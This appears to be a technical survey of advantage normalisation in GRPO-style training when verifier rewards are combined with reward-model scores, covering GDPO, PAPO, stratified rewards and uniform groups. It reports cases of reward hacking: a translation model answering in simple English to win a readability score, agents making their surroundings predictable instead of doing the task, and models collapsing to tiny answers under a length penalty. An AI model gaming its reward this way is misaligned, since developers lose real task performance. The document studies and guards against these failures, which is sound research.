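The third step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, because each reward's advantages add up to zero within every group and the batch mean is therefore already zero. The division doesn't change the advantages' order or signs, but it stops them from growing as developers add more rewards. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

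*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed the same sum without the batch step, and derived the correlation between each reward and the final advantage. Under a plain sum, the correlation depends on the rewards' standard deviations, so the reward that varies most tends to dominate. Under separate normalisation with equal weights, two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their scales.

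In the running example, the plain sum of the verifier's result and the reward-model score has a correlation of 0.98 with the reward-model score and 0 with the verifier's result. Normalising each signal separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.64. They would be 0.71 if the two signals were uncorrelated, but here the signals have a slight negative correlation. As with group standardisation, using the drifted scores from earlier would not change the advantages.

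### Two rollouts and two binary rewards

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a different problem, which they call reward collapse. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and each rollout can earn two rewards, each 0 or 1, for a total of 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages before batch normalisation, calculated with the sample standard deviation, as in their paper. With the population standard deviation, 0.71 becomes 1 and 1.41 becomes 2.

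| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO on the summed reward | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a group of two rollouts, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO makes the update twice as strong when the better rollout scores higher on both rewards as when it scores higher on only one. Mean-only normalisation also separates these cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 for one reward and ±1 for both, but Liu and colleagues count far fewer distinct advantages under it than under GDPO in larger groups.

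Another of their examples is wrong. They consider three rollouts, each with a total reward of 1, where the first reward is 1, 1 and 0 and the second is 0, 0 and 1. They write that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages. With the population standard deviation, the advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, so they sum to zero for every rollout. With two equally weighted binary rewards, this happens whenever every total is 1.

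The collapse may also not always be a fault. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper about image captions, proves that when rewards are simply summed and the other answers are held fixed, an answer's advantage depends only on its total reward. That seems right if the total expresses what the developer wants, but if one reward has a larger spread than intended, the total is the wrong target.

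Reward-model scores rarely tie, so the number of distinct advantages matters less for them than for format checks. When a verifier is combined with a reward model, the main benefit of GDPO is control over their relative weight. A plain sum gives the reward model a weight of λσ_s/σ_v relative to the verifier, which varies from group to group, whereas GDPO fixes it at w_s/w_v in every group where both signals vary.

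### The example under equal weights

With both weights set to 1, GDPO gives the following advantages before batch normalisation.

| Rollout | From the verifier | From the reward model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| B (correct) | 1 | −0.73 | 0.27 |
| C (wrong) | −1 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| D (wrong) | −1 | −1.10 | −2.10 |

This is better than the plain sum, which discouraged B and gave C the highest advantage. But C still ranks above B, and the update reinforces a wrong answer. Equal scales give the reward model as much influence as the verifier, which is too much when the answer it scores highest is wrong.

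Suppose a group has two rollouts, one correct and one wrong. The verifier contributes an advantage of +1 to the correct one and −1 to the wrong one. If the reward model scores the wrong one higher, it contributes −1 to the correct one and +1 to the wrong one, however small the gap between its scores. The summed advantages are then both zero, and the group has no effect on training.

A lower weight on the reward model fixes this. In the example, when w_v is 1, any w_s below 0.91 puts B above C. With w_s = 0.5, the sums are 1.18, 0.63, −0.27 and −1.55, so the update also pushes every answer in the right direction.

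We can find a weight that is safe for every mixed group. The verifier's advantages for correct and incorrect answers differ by 1/σ_v, which is at least 2, because σ_v is never above 0.5. Two standardised scores in a group of N differ by at most √(2N). Correctness order therefore holds whenever

$$\frac{w_s}{w_v} < \frac{2}{\sqrt{2N}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}.$$

The limit is 0.71 for groups of four, 0.5 for groups of eight and 0.35 for groups of sixteen. Equal weights exceed the limit for any group larger than two.

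### GDPO with format and length rewards

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The extra rewards came from rules about format, length and program errors, so these experiments don't show how the method handles a reward model's scores.

In the tool-calling test, a language model had to choose software functions and fill in their arguments. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Two small Qwen2.5 models trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per prompt. The results are averages over five runs.

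| Model | Reward handling | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO on the sum | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Sum, mean-only normalisation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | Before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO on the sum | 39.20% | 81.64% |
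| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures for both models, and five runs make this stronger evidence than most results in the field. The correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's, so the plain sum probably gave format too little weight. Mean-only normalisation keeps that imbalance, and the model trained with it never learned the format. The comparison doesn't include a sum with a higher weight on format, which might have closed some of the gap with GDPO.

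The mathematics test paired a correctness reward of 0 or 1 with a length reward, which was 1 if the answer had at most 4,000 tokens. The models trained for 500 steps with sixteen rollouts per prompt. The figures below are the published accuracies averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
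| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

GDPO's accuracy gain over GRPO is clear only for the smallest model. Across fifteen comparisons, GDPO was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. On AIME, a difficult competition benchmark, the share of overlong answers from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 85.6% before training to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO.

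The way GDPO treats rare failures could explain this. Suppose that half of sixteen answers are correct and only one answer, a correct one, is too long. The standard deviation of the length reward is then small, so that answer's length advantage is −3.87. Its total advantage is −2.87, while a wrong answer of acceptable length gets −0.74. Under the plain sum, both would get −0.88. GDPO thus discourages the long correct answer about four times as strongly as a short wrong one. This keeps answers short, but it is another way equal weights can rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

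When training used two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on all four programming benchmarks. Adding a third reward, for error-free code, shrank the differences to between −0.3 and +0.7 points, although GDPO still produced fewer program errors and overlong answers.

### Separate normalisation with graded scores

Three other papers apply separate normalisation to scores that are more like a reward model's.

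Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using two rewards: BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and a formula for how easy the Japanese is to read. The readability score varied more, so GRPO on the summed rewards mostly optimised readability. One model avoided difficult Japanese by answering in simple English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% after training with separate normalisation. The judge also favoured separate normalisation for the other two English–Japanese models and both English–Chinese ones.

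Ye and colleagues scored image captions for precision, coverage and language quality, each between 0 and 1. When they summed the scores before normalising, training lowered the model's DCScore, a measure of correct and complete detail, from 43.3 to 38.0 and shortened its captions. Training with GDPO raised the score to 52.0. The shared range didn't prevent the failure, since rewards can have very different spreads within the same limits.

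The most direct test of whether to normalise rewards before or after adding them is an ablation by Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) in *Two is better than one*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics without reference answers, using two rewards. One is the share of the seven rollouts that reach the same final answer. The other, self-certainty, measures how confidently the model predicts each token. One run normalised the rewards separately and then added them, while the other added the weighted raw rewards and then normalised the sum. Both runs used the same prompts, random seeds and other settings.

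| | Separate normalisation | Sum first, then normalise |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on GSM8K | 73.0% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy at step 280 | 67.2% | 46.5% |

Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward influenced the update. When they summed the rewards before normalising, self-certainty had 10 to 20 times as much influence as answer agreement. When they normalised each reward separately, the two had similar influence. This makes it convincing that, as they argue, the reward with the larger spread had dominated the update.

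The 20.7-point gap at step 280 needs more caution because it comes from a single run of each version, and training in this setup can fail suddenly. In another run, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% within 20 steps. Because the gap was measured at one late step, it may partly depend on when each run began to fail. Answer agreement also cannot replace a verifier, since all seven rollouts can agree on a wrong answer.

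All three experiments compared separate normalisation with a sum of rewards whose spreads were badly matched. It may help less when the developers have already chosen sensible weights. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with seven weighted rewards, each at most 1, and gave the largest weight to passing every test. GRPO's and GDPO's average scores on four benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points at each of three model sizes from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO led by 48.9% to 47.3%.

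Hu and colleagues propose another normalisation, which had the highest average at every size. It keeps the summed reward but replaces the standard deviation in GRPO's divisor with a number based on the correlations between rewards. This changes how strongly each group counts but not the balance between rewards within the group. In the running example with λ = 1, the advantages would be 1.17, −1.17, 2.74 and −2.74, so C would still come first. The method assumes the developer has already put the rewards on suitable scales.

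### Conditioned rewards

Liu and colleagues found that adjusting the reward weights alone doesn't reliably give correctness priority. In the mathematics test, the model learned within about 100 steps to keep its answers short, but its accuracy fell during that time. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the number of overlong answers, which clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

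The proposed remedy is to make the easier reward depend on the harder one, which has priority. An answer keeps its easier reward $r_k$ if its harder reward $r_l$ is at least a threshold $t$, and gets 0 instead of $r_k$ otherwise.

An answer then earns the length reward only if it is short enough and correct. GDPO normalises this gated length reward separately from the correctness reward. In the earlier case of sixteen answers, the long correct answer would get an advantage of 0.12 and the short wrong ones −1.88, so the correct answer would again rank above the wrong ones.

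The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B with the plain and conditioned length rewards. The averages cover the same five benchmarks as before.

| Length reward | Method | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Overlong answers on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GRPO on the sum | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Plain | GDPO | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditioned | GRPO on the sum | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
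| Conditioned | GDPO | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning raised GDPO's average accuracy by 1.4 points but led to more overlong answers. Most of the accuracy gain came from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Conditioning also made the effect of the weights more predictable, since the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the weight on the conditioned reward fell.

A developer could condition the reward model's score in the same way. In the running example, this gives scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the same as the raw product. Normalising these scores and adding the verifier's advantages gives 2.68, 0.85, −1.76 and −1.76, so both correct answers now rank above both wrong ones.

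As with the raw product, this depends on A and B having positive scores. If the reward model's offset were 5 points lower, A would score −1 and B −4. The sums would then be 1.15 for A, −0.68 for B and −0.24 for each wrong answer, which puts B below both wrong answers. If the developer first converts the scores to a non-negative scale, for example with a sigmoid, correct answers rank above wrong ones at any positive weight.

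The practitioner's book *What Broke & Why* reaches a similar conclusion from four failed training runs that normalised several rewards separately, a method it calls GDPO. None of them beat a baseline that combined its rewards into one gated reward. The book attributes the failure of the first run, which used five rewards, to the extra rewards diluting the correctness reward. It recommends giving extra rewards only for correct answers instead of normalising them alongside correctness. But the run closest to this advice, which gated the extra rewards, also failed to learn and ran out of memory at about step 213. The runs are a reason to watch for dilution, but they don't show that gating fixes it.

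### PAPO compares only the correct answers

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, leave wrong answers out of the quality comparison altogether. Their method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization, adds two advantages. The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO advantage for correctness, computed over the whole group. The process advantage compares the quality of the reasoning, using a mean and standard deviation from the correct answers alone. If C is the set of correct answers and q is the quality score, then

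$$A_i^{\text{proc}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i - \text{mean}_C(q)}{\text{std}_C(q)} & \text{if answer } i \text{ is correct and } C \text{ has at least two members},\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The quality score comes from the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which reads the problem, a reference solution and the model's answer. It gives 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for reasoning with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for reasoning with fatal flaws. Tan and colleagues call this judge a process reward model, but it scores the solution as a whole rather than step by step.

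If we use the reward-model scores from the running example as q, A and B get process advantages of +1 and −1. The totals for A, B, C and D are then 2, 0, −1 and −1. C's score of 7 has no effect, so the developer wouldn't need to compute it. But the update no longer reinforces B, even though B is correct.

Like stratified normalisation, PAPO magnifies small differences, so B's total would be 0 however narrowly A outscored it. The three-level rubric gives some protection, since two solutions of similar quality usually get the same score and therefore no process advantage. A reward model's scores almost never tie, so they would not give this protection. Tan and colleagues list learned reward models among the signals they have not yet tested with PAPO.

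### PAPO's results

Tan and colleagues trained five language models on 20,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of programming problems. They report averages over three seeds. Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, when trained with PAPO, and 46.3% when trained with GRPO on correctness alone.

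PAPO scored higher in 28 of the 30 comparisons across the five models and six benchmarks. It scored lower only with the smallest Qwen model, on AIME 2025 and the science questions. The average gain over the six benchmarks ranged from 3.1 to 5.3 points, depending on the model.

PAPO's 51.3% and GRPO's 46.3% are their best results during training. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates both results, but it doesn't seem to have created the gap. By the end of training, GRPO had fallen to 43.0% while PAPO was still at its best, so the gap had grown to 8.3 points.

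The judge adds new information to training because it is larger than any of the trained models and reads a reference solution, whereas the correctness check uses only the final answer. The comparison with GRPO therefore doesn't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of how the rewards are combined. A stronger setup, with a 120-billion-parameter judge and a five-level rubric, raised OlympiadBench accuracy to 54.7%, but it changed both the judge and the rubric.

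Control runs show that the judge's scores carry useful information. When Tan and colleagues replaced them with random scores from the same three levels, the model peaked at 42.4% on OlympiadBench and ended at 37.4%. In the matched runs, correctness alone peaked at 45.0% and PAPO at 50.0%. Giving correct answers nonzero advantages is therefore not enough to improve training, and a poor quality score can make training worse than using none.

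The judge also agreed with human graders on 94.6% of 332 correct answers. The graders gave about 72% of these answers the top score of 1, so a judge that always gave 1 would have agreed with them that often.

### Why did multiplying the rewards do worse?

Tan and colleagues also tested the plain product of correctness and the judge's score. Another variant kept the two advantages separate but set every wrong answer's quality score to 0 and normalised the quality scores over the whole group. This variant is GDPO's conditioned reward without the batch step. All results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

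| Design | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 10.8% | 10.8% | 46.3% | 80.2% |
| Product of the two rewards | 12.1% | 10.2% | 46.7% | 80.2% |
| Separate advantages, quality normalised over all answers | 12.5% | 10.4% | 49.6% | 81.2% |
| PAPO | 15.8% | 13.1% | 51.3% | 82.3% |

The product did hardly better than correctness alone, but it avoided the collapse that occurred when the judge's score was the only reward. Conditioning with separate advantages provided about two thirds of PAPO's gain on OlympiadBench, and restricting the comparison to correct answers provided the rest. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single problem.

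Tan and colleagues attribute the product's poor result partly to groups in which every answer is correct and the quality scores are similar, where they say a single GRPO normalisation leaves the advantages close to zero. But the advantages are all close to zero only if the scores are exactly equal, because GRPO rescales any nonzero spread to a standard deviation of one. If four correct answers score 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the product gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. PAPO gives the same advantages, because it normalises the quality scores over the correct answers, which here are the whole group, and its outcome advantage is zero. If the scores tie, both methods give zero. The two designs can therefore differ only in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

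Their second explanation is that, in those groups, the gap between correct and wrong answers dominates the single normalisation and suppresses the differences in quality. We can check this with a group of eight answers, where four are wrong and the four correct ones score 1, 1, 1 and 0.5.

| Design | Three best answers | Weaker correct answer | Four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two rewards | 1.21 | 0.13 | −0.94 |
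| Separate advantages, quality normalised over all answers | 2.21 | 1.13 | −1.94 |
| PAPO | 1.58 | −0.73 | −1.00 |

PAPO does give more weight to differences in quality. Its gap between the best and the weaker correct answers is 2.31, against 1.08 for the product. But suppression can't explain why the design in the middle row did better than the product, because that design's gap is also 1.08 and is a smaller share of the total once the correctness advantage is added.

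Compared with the product, the middle design gives mixed groups more weight relative to all-correct ones and separates correct answers more firmly from wrong ones. It also distinguishes a correct answer with fatally flawed reasoning from a wrong answer, while the product gives both 0. Any of these differences might have helped, but without more runs, the improvement could also be due to chance.

Tan and colleagues show that PAPO beats the plain product, which is a weak form of gating. A gate that guaranteed correct answers a minimum reward would have been a stronger baseline, because it would keep correct but poorly argued answers above wrong ones while still using a single normalisation. Their result doesn't show how PAPO compares with such a gate.

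### When PAPO breaks correctness order

Even though PAPO ignores the quality of wrong answers, a correct answer can still rank below them if its process advantage is negative enough.

If fourteen of sixteen answers are correct, the outcome advantage is 0.38 for each correct answer and −2.65 for each wrong one. If thirteen of the correct answers get a quality score of 1 and the other gets 0.5, the lower-scoring answer has a process advantage of −3.61 and a total advantage of −3.23. The update therefore discourages a correct answer with a minor flaw more strongly than it discourages either wrong answer.

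In general, suppose c of the N answers are correct. The outcome advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by N/√(c(N−c)), and the lowest possible process advantage is −√(c−1), which occurs when one correct answer scores below all the others and the others tie. If the process advantage has a weight λ, correctness order holds in every case if

$$\lambda\sqrt{c-1} < \frac{N}{\sqrt{c(N-c)}}$$

for every c from 2 to N−1.

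Tan and colleagues used groups of eight in their main experiments and groups of four in one ablation, with λ = 1. The condition holds at both sizes, so correct answers always ranked above wrong ones in their published results. The margin is very small, though. With six correct answers out of eight, a lone low-scoring correct answer can get an advantage of −1.66 while the wrong ones get −1.73. The condition fails for groups of nine or more.

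The method allows correct answers to have negative advantages. Tan and colleagues report that the lowest advantage among correct answers in training was about −1.49, and they consider this useful for discouraging poor reasoning. But if the judge mistakenly gives a low score to a sound but unusual solution, the update discourages that solution almost as strongly as it would a wrong one.

A developer who wants larger groups can keep correct responses ranked above incorrect ones by lowering the weight λ. The largest λ that preserves this order is about 0.68 for groups of sixteen and 0.47 for groups of thirty-two. Lowering λ may reduce the benefit, since halving it in groups of eight lowered OlympiadBench accuracy by about 3 points.

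## Handling groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong when the verifier is the only source of reward, so these groups are the best reason to use a reward model. A poor reward model can also do the most damage in them, because its scores alone determine which answers the update reinforces.

Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong can become more common during training. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with correctness rewards alone, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. With PAPO, which also compares the quality of correct answers, the share was about 44%. PAPO adds no signal when every answer is wrong, so the difference must come mainly from groups in which every answer was right.

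### Why a narrow range doesn't limit the reward model

If the verifier had rejected all four answers in the running example, stratified normalisation would put them in one class, with rewards between −α and α. With α = 0.05, the rewards for A, B, C and D would be 0.007, −0.036, 0.05 and −0.05.

These differences are tiny, as intended, but so is their standard deviation, 0.039. When GRPO divides by it, the advantages become 0.37, −0.73, 1.46 and −1.10, exactly what the reward model would give if there were no verifier. To see why, write $u_i$ for an answer's position between the lowest score (0) and the highest (1). Its reward is $-\alpha + 2\alpha u_i$, so

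$$A_i = \frac{2\alpha\,(u_i - \text{mean}(u))}{2\alpha\,\text{std}(u)} = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}.$$

The range α cancels when rewards are divided by their standard deviation, so reducing α has no effect until the standard deviation is about as small as the constant that implementations add to the divisor. If that constant is one millionth, α would have to be about one millionth too.

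The range β cancels in the same way when every answer is correct, but this does less harm. The update would discourage B and D even though they are correct, but the answers it reinforced would also be correct. When every answer is wrong, the advantages still add up to zero, so the update must reinforce at least one wrong answer unless all the scores tie. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage.

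Mean-only normalisation doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so α keeps its effect. The advantages are 0.01, −0.03, 0.06 and −0.04. Under the same rule, the largest advantage in the original mixed group was 0.55, about ten times the largest here.

A weight also keeps its effect if the developer applies it after normalising. GDPO standardises the reward model's scores and then multiplies them by w_s, so with w_s = 0.5 the advantages before its batch step are 0.18, −0.37, 0.73 and −0.55. PAPO also applies its weight on quality after normalising. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward formula alone how much influence the reward model will have.

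### Two experiments in which small rewards took over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar cancellation for language-model agents that fail every attempt at a task, and tests it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agents got a reward for completing the task, plus a small reward whenever their predictions of what they would observe next became more accurate. In all three runs, with the prediction reward weighted at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the chores, and success fell to 1% or less.

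Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. When Wang kept the division but skipped groups in which every attempt failed, success was still 9.9 points lower. No version of the prediction reward measurably improved on the matching baseline.

In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) found the same problem on grade-school mathematics. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and every answer lost up to 0.3 for length, so the shortest wrong answer in an all-wrong group scored best. Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 40 steps with five answers per prompt, starting from about 71.5% accuracy. The table shows final accuracy with different rules for ignoring groups.

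| Groups the update ignores | GRPO, average of four runs | Mean-only normalisation, one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Groups with equal combined rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Groups with equal correctness | 75.4% | 73.8% |

In the runs that collapsed, the model ended up writing answers of about 3 to 18 tokens. Reducing the maximum penalty to 0.1 didn't prevent this. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems showed the same pattern in single runs. When the update included every group, its final accuracy was 0% under GRPO and 67.5% under mean-only normalisation.

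Neither experiment used a learned reward model, and a length penalty is unusually easy to exploit. Yu saw no collapse when the reward favoured longer wrong answers or wrong answers in the expected format, although each test was a single short run. Amplification seems dangerous mainly when the model can easily raise its score in a way that stops it from solving the problem.

### Dropping uniform groups

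The table shows the results of applying several remedies to the example with all four answers marked wrong and α = 0.05. The result for batch-level scaling is for a batch in which half the groups are like this one and half are like the original mixed group.

| Treatment | Advantages of A, B, C, D | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.37, −0.73, 1.46, −1.10 | The reward model has full influence |
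| Dropping the group | No update | More rollouts |
| Mean-only normalisation | 0.01, −0.03, 0.06, −0.04 | Less weight on very hard and very easy prompts |
| Batch-level scaling | 0.04, −0.08, 0.16, −0.12 | A group's weight depends on the rest of the batch |
| Divisor of at least 0.4 | 0.04, −0.07, 0.14, −0.11 | The right minimum depends on group size |
| Weight of 0.1 on uniform groups | 0.04, −0.07, 0.15, −0.11 | One more setting to tune |
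| Using scores only when all answers are right | No update | Nothing learned from the hardest prompts |

When correctness is the only reward, the standard choice is to drop groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this through dynamic sampling. It generates answers to more prompts than it needs, discards these groups, and continues until the batch is full.

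This uses more compute because DAPO discards a group only after generating all its answers, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out. If two thirds of groups are uniform, as in Xin's count, DAPO has to generate about three groups for each one it uses in an update. Yu's run with DAPO's own training software needed 69 generation batches of 96 prompts for 40 updates of 32 prompts each, or about five groups for each one used, although some of the excess came from generating prompts in large batches.

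A developer who adds a reward model to this software needs to make sure the filter still checks correctness. Reward-model scores almost never tie, so a filter on the combined reward would keep nearly every uniform group. Changing only what the filter checks reduced the final accuracy of Yu's model from 76.3% to 16.0%. This mistake produced no error message, and training seemed to take less compute because the software never had to generate a second batch.

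Choosing prompts before generating answers avoids much of the waste from such groups. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small second model to predict how much the verifier's results will vary on each prompt, and select the prompts with the highest predictions. Across five language models on their main dataset, this method matched GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer training steps.

Dropping or avoiding uniform groups is safe, but it removes most of the reason for using a reward model. Dynamic sampling may provide much of a reward model's benefit, so it makes sense to compare any reward-model design with it at equal compute.

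### Learning from uniform groups without a reward model

A group of wrong answers can still show that the model has become worse at a prompt. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each prompt's success rate from its current and earlier answers, giving less weight to the earlier ones. It then uses this rate to calculate the mean and standard deviation for the advantages.

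Suppose a model gets two of four answers to a prompt right the first time and none right the second time. With the discount Kim and colleagues used for their smaller model, the estimated success rate is 19%, and each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.49. Given the same total number of rollouts, this method beat both GRPO and DAPO. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it beat GRPO by 3.4 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 2.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The method relies on repeated passes over the same prompts, so it would help less on a very large dataset that the model goes through only once.

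*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead adds made-up rewards to uniform groups before normalising them. If a group has four correct answers and one made-up reward of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.2 and each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5. When every answer is wrong, each answer gets a negative advantage.

Both methods treat all the answers in a uniform group alike, so they can't favour a nearly correct answer over a nonsensical one. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) distinguishes between wrong answers by penalising them according to the language model's confidence. It reports improvements for both Llama and Qwen models. These alternatives recover some information from all-wrong groups without a separate network that the language model could learn to exploit.

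### Keeping the scores but limiting their influence

Mean-only normalisation is easy to enable, and with stratified rewards the reward model's arbitrary scale is not a problem. Batch-level scaling also subtracts each group's mean, but then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes why the choice of divisor for advantages matters when training a model to recommend products or other items. If the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, dividing by each group's own standard deviation can give a group containing one item with a single vote advantages as large as those in a group containing an item that all 40 named. This division made one 3-billion-parameter model diverge. In a 2-billion-parameter model with a control on answer length, training was stable and the division helped.

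Neither method fully limits the reward model's influence when few groups contain both right and wrong answers. If a batch has no such groups, batch-level scaling restores the differences in reward-model scores to full size. Mean-only normalisation keeps the advantages small, but most training software uses the Adam optimiser, which scales updates according to recent gradients and could offset part of the reduction.

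A minimum on the divisor avoids the first of these problems. Instead of adding a tiny constant, the developer divides by

$$\max(\text{std}(r),\,\sigma_{\min}).$$

Tan and colleagues use this form with a very small minimum. With stratified rewards and α = β = 0.05, a minimum of 0.4 leaves every mixed group of four unchanged, because the standard deviation of its rewards is always higher. The same is true of a minimum of 0.30 for groups of eight and 0.22 for groups of sixteen.

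The minimum also helps when the reward model gives all the answers in a group nearly equal scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt, and finds that halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples this bound if everything else stays the same. A larger divisor prevents this amplification. Min–max rescaling can stretch tiny differences before the division, so a developer who uses it has to prevent that too.

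A separate weight on uniform groups is easier to interpret. With a weight of 0.1, the reward model has one tenth of its usual influence in every uniform group, whatever the range of its scores. The developer has to apply this weight after normalisation, or GRPO will cancel it as it cancels α. The weight can also differ between all-correct and all-wrong groups.

### Disagreement over grading wrong answers

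Developers could use the reward model's scores when every answer is correct but not when every answer is wrong, as PAPO and gates do. In a small test of gates by Tu and colleagues, giving wrong answers no credit worked slightly better. Gates also remove the problem Yu found. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proves for groups of two that a length penalty on wrong answers keeps producing advantages however small the difference in length. Those advantages disappear if the penalty applies only to correct answers.

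Tao and colleagues found that grading wrong answers with reward-model scores was more useful than grading correct ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on easy-to-verify problems. When they graded only the wrong answers and kept the verifier's reward for correct ones, the model reached 61.4% accuracy on the easy-to-verify tests and 68.4% on the hard-to-verify ones. In the comparison, which apparently graded only the correct answers, it reached 59.4% and 62.2%. With HERO, which grades both, it reached 62.0% and 73.2%.

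The 6.2-point difference on the hard-to-verify tests is only about 1.5 standard errors if it was measured on the same 250 problems as the other ablations. The result supports grading wrong answers but doesn't establish how much it helps.

Tan and colleagues argue that grading wrong answers lets a model raise its quality score without solving the problem. Their comparison of correct-only and whole-group normalisation doesn't test this, because neither version ranked one wrong answer above another.

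In a less prominent but more relevant experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced the quality score with answer length and compared lengths either among correct answers only or across the whole group. The table gives OlympiadBench accuracy in matched runs.

| Signal added to correctness | Answers compared | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's quality score | Correct only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
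| Length | Correct only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length | All | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Rewarding length among correct answers eventually did some harm, but rewarding it among all answers destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. This is strong evidence that a bad signal is more dangerous when it can reinforce wrong answers. It is weaker evidence about a good reward model, since nobody would choose length as a measure of quality.

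Even accurate partial credit can slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers tasks with several requirements, where a developer could reward an answer for each requirement it meets or only for meeting them all. Its analysis suggests that a model trained with partial rewards can stall on partly correct answers if it is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. This is often the case when every answer in a group is wrong.

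In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), a failed attempt earns a capped reward based on how similar its code is to the code of successful attempts in the same group. This uses some information from wrong answers in mixed groups, but all-wrong groups remain unused because they have no successful attempt to compare against.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

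Some of the answers that Tao and colleagues graded as wrong may have been correct. If C were correct, for example, its advantage of 1.46 would be what the developer wanted. But such grading errors probably don't explain much of the result, because they should have been uncommon on the easy-to-verify training problems.

Wrongful rejections could matter more on hard-to-verify problems. Tao and colleagues found that α = 0.05 worked best when the training problems were easy to verify, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on a mixture of easy- and hard-to-verify problems. They attribute this to the reward model playing a larger role when many answers fail the verifier. With standard GRPO, however, α has no effect on all-wrong groups, so any real benefit must come from groups with both right and wrong answers.

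The type of scorer is a more convincing explanation. Tao and colleagues used a reward model with a continuous scale, whereas Tan and colleagues used a judge with three levels. Under that rubric, most wrong answers should score 0, so an occasional judging error can have a very large effect. If the judge mistakenly gives one of eight wrong answers a score of 0.5 and the others 0, standard GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The next update makes similar answers more likely.

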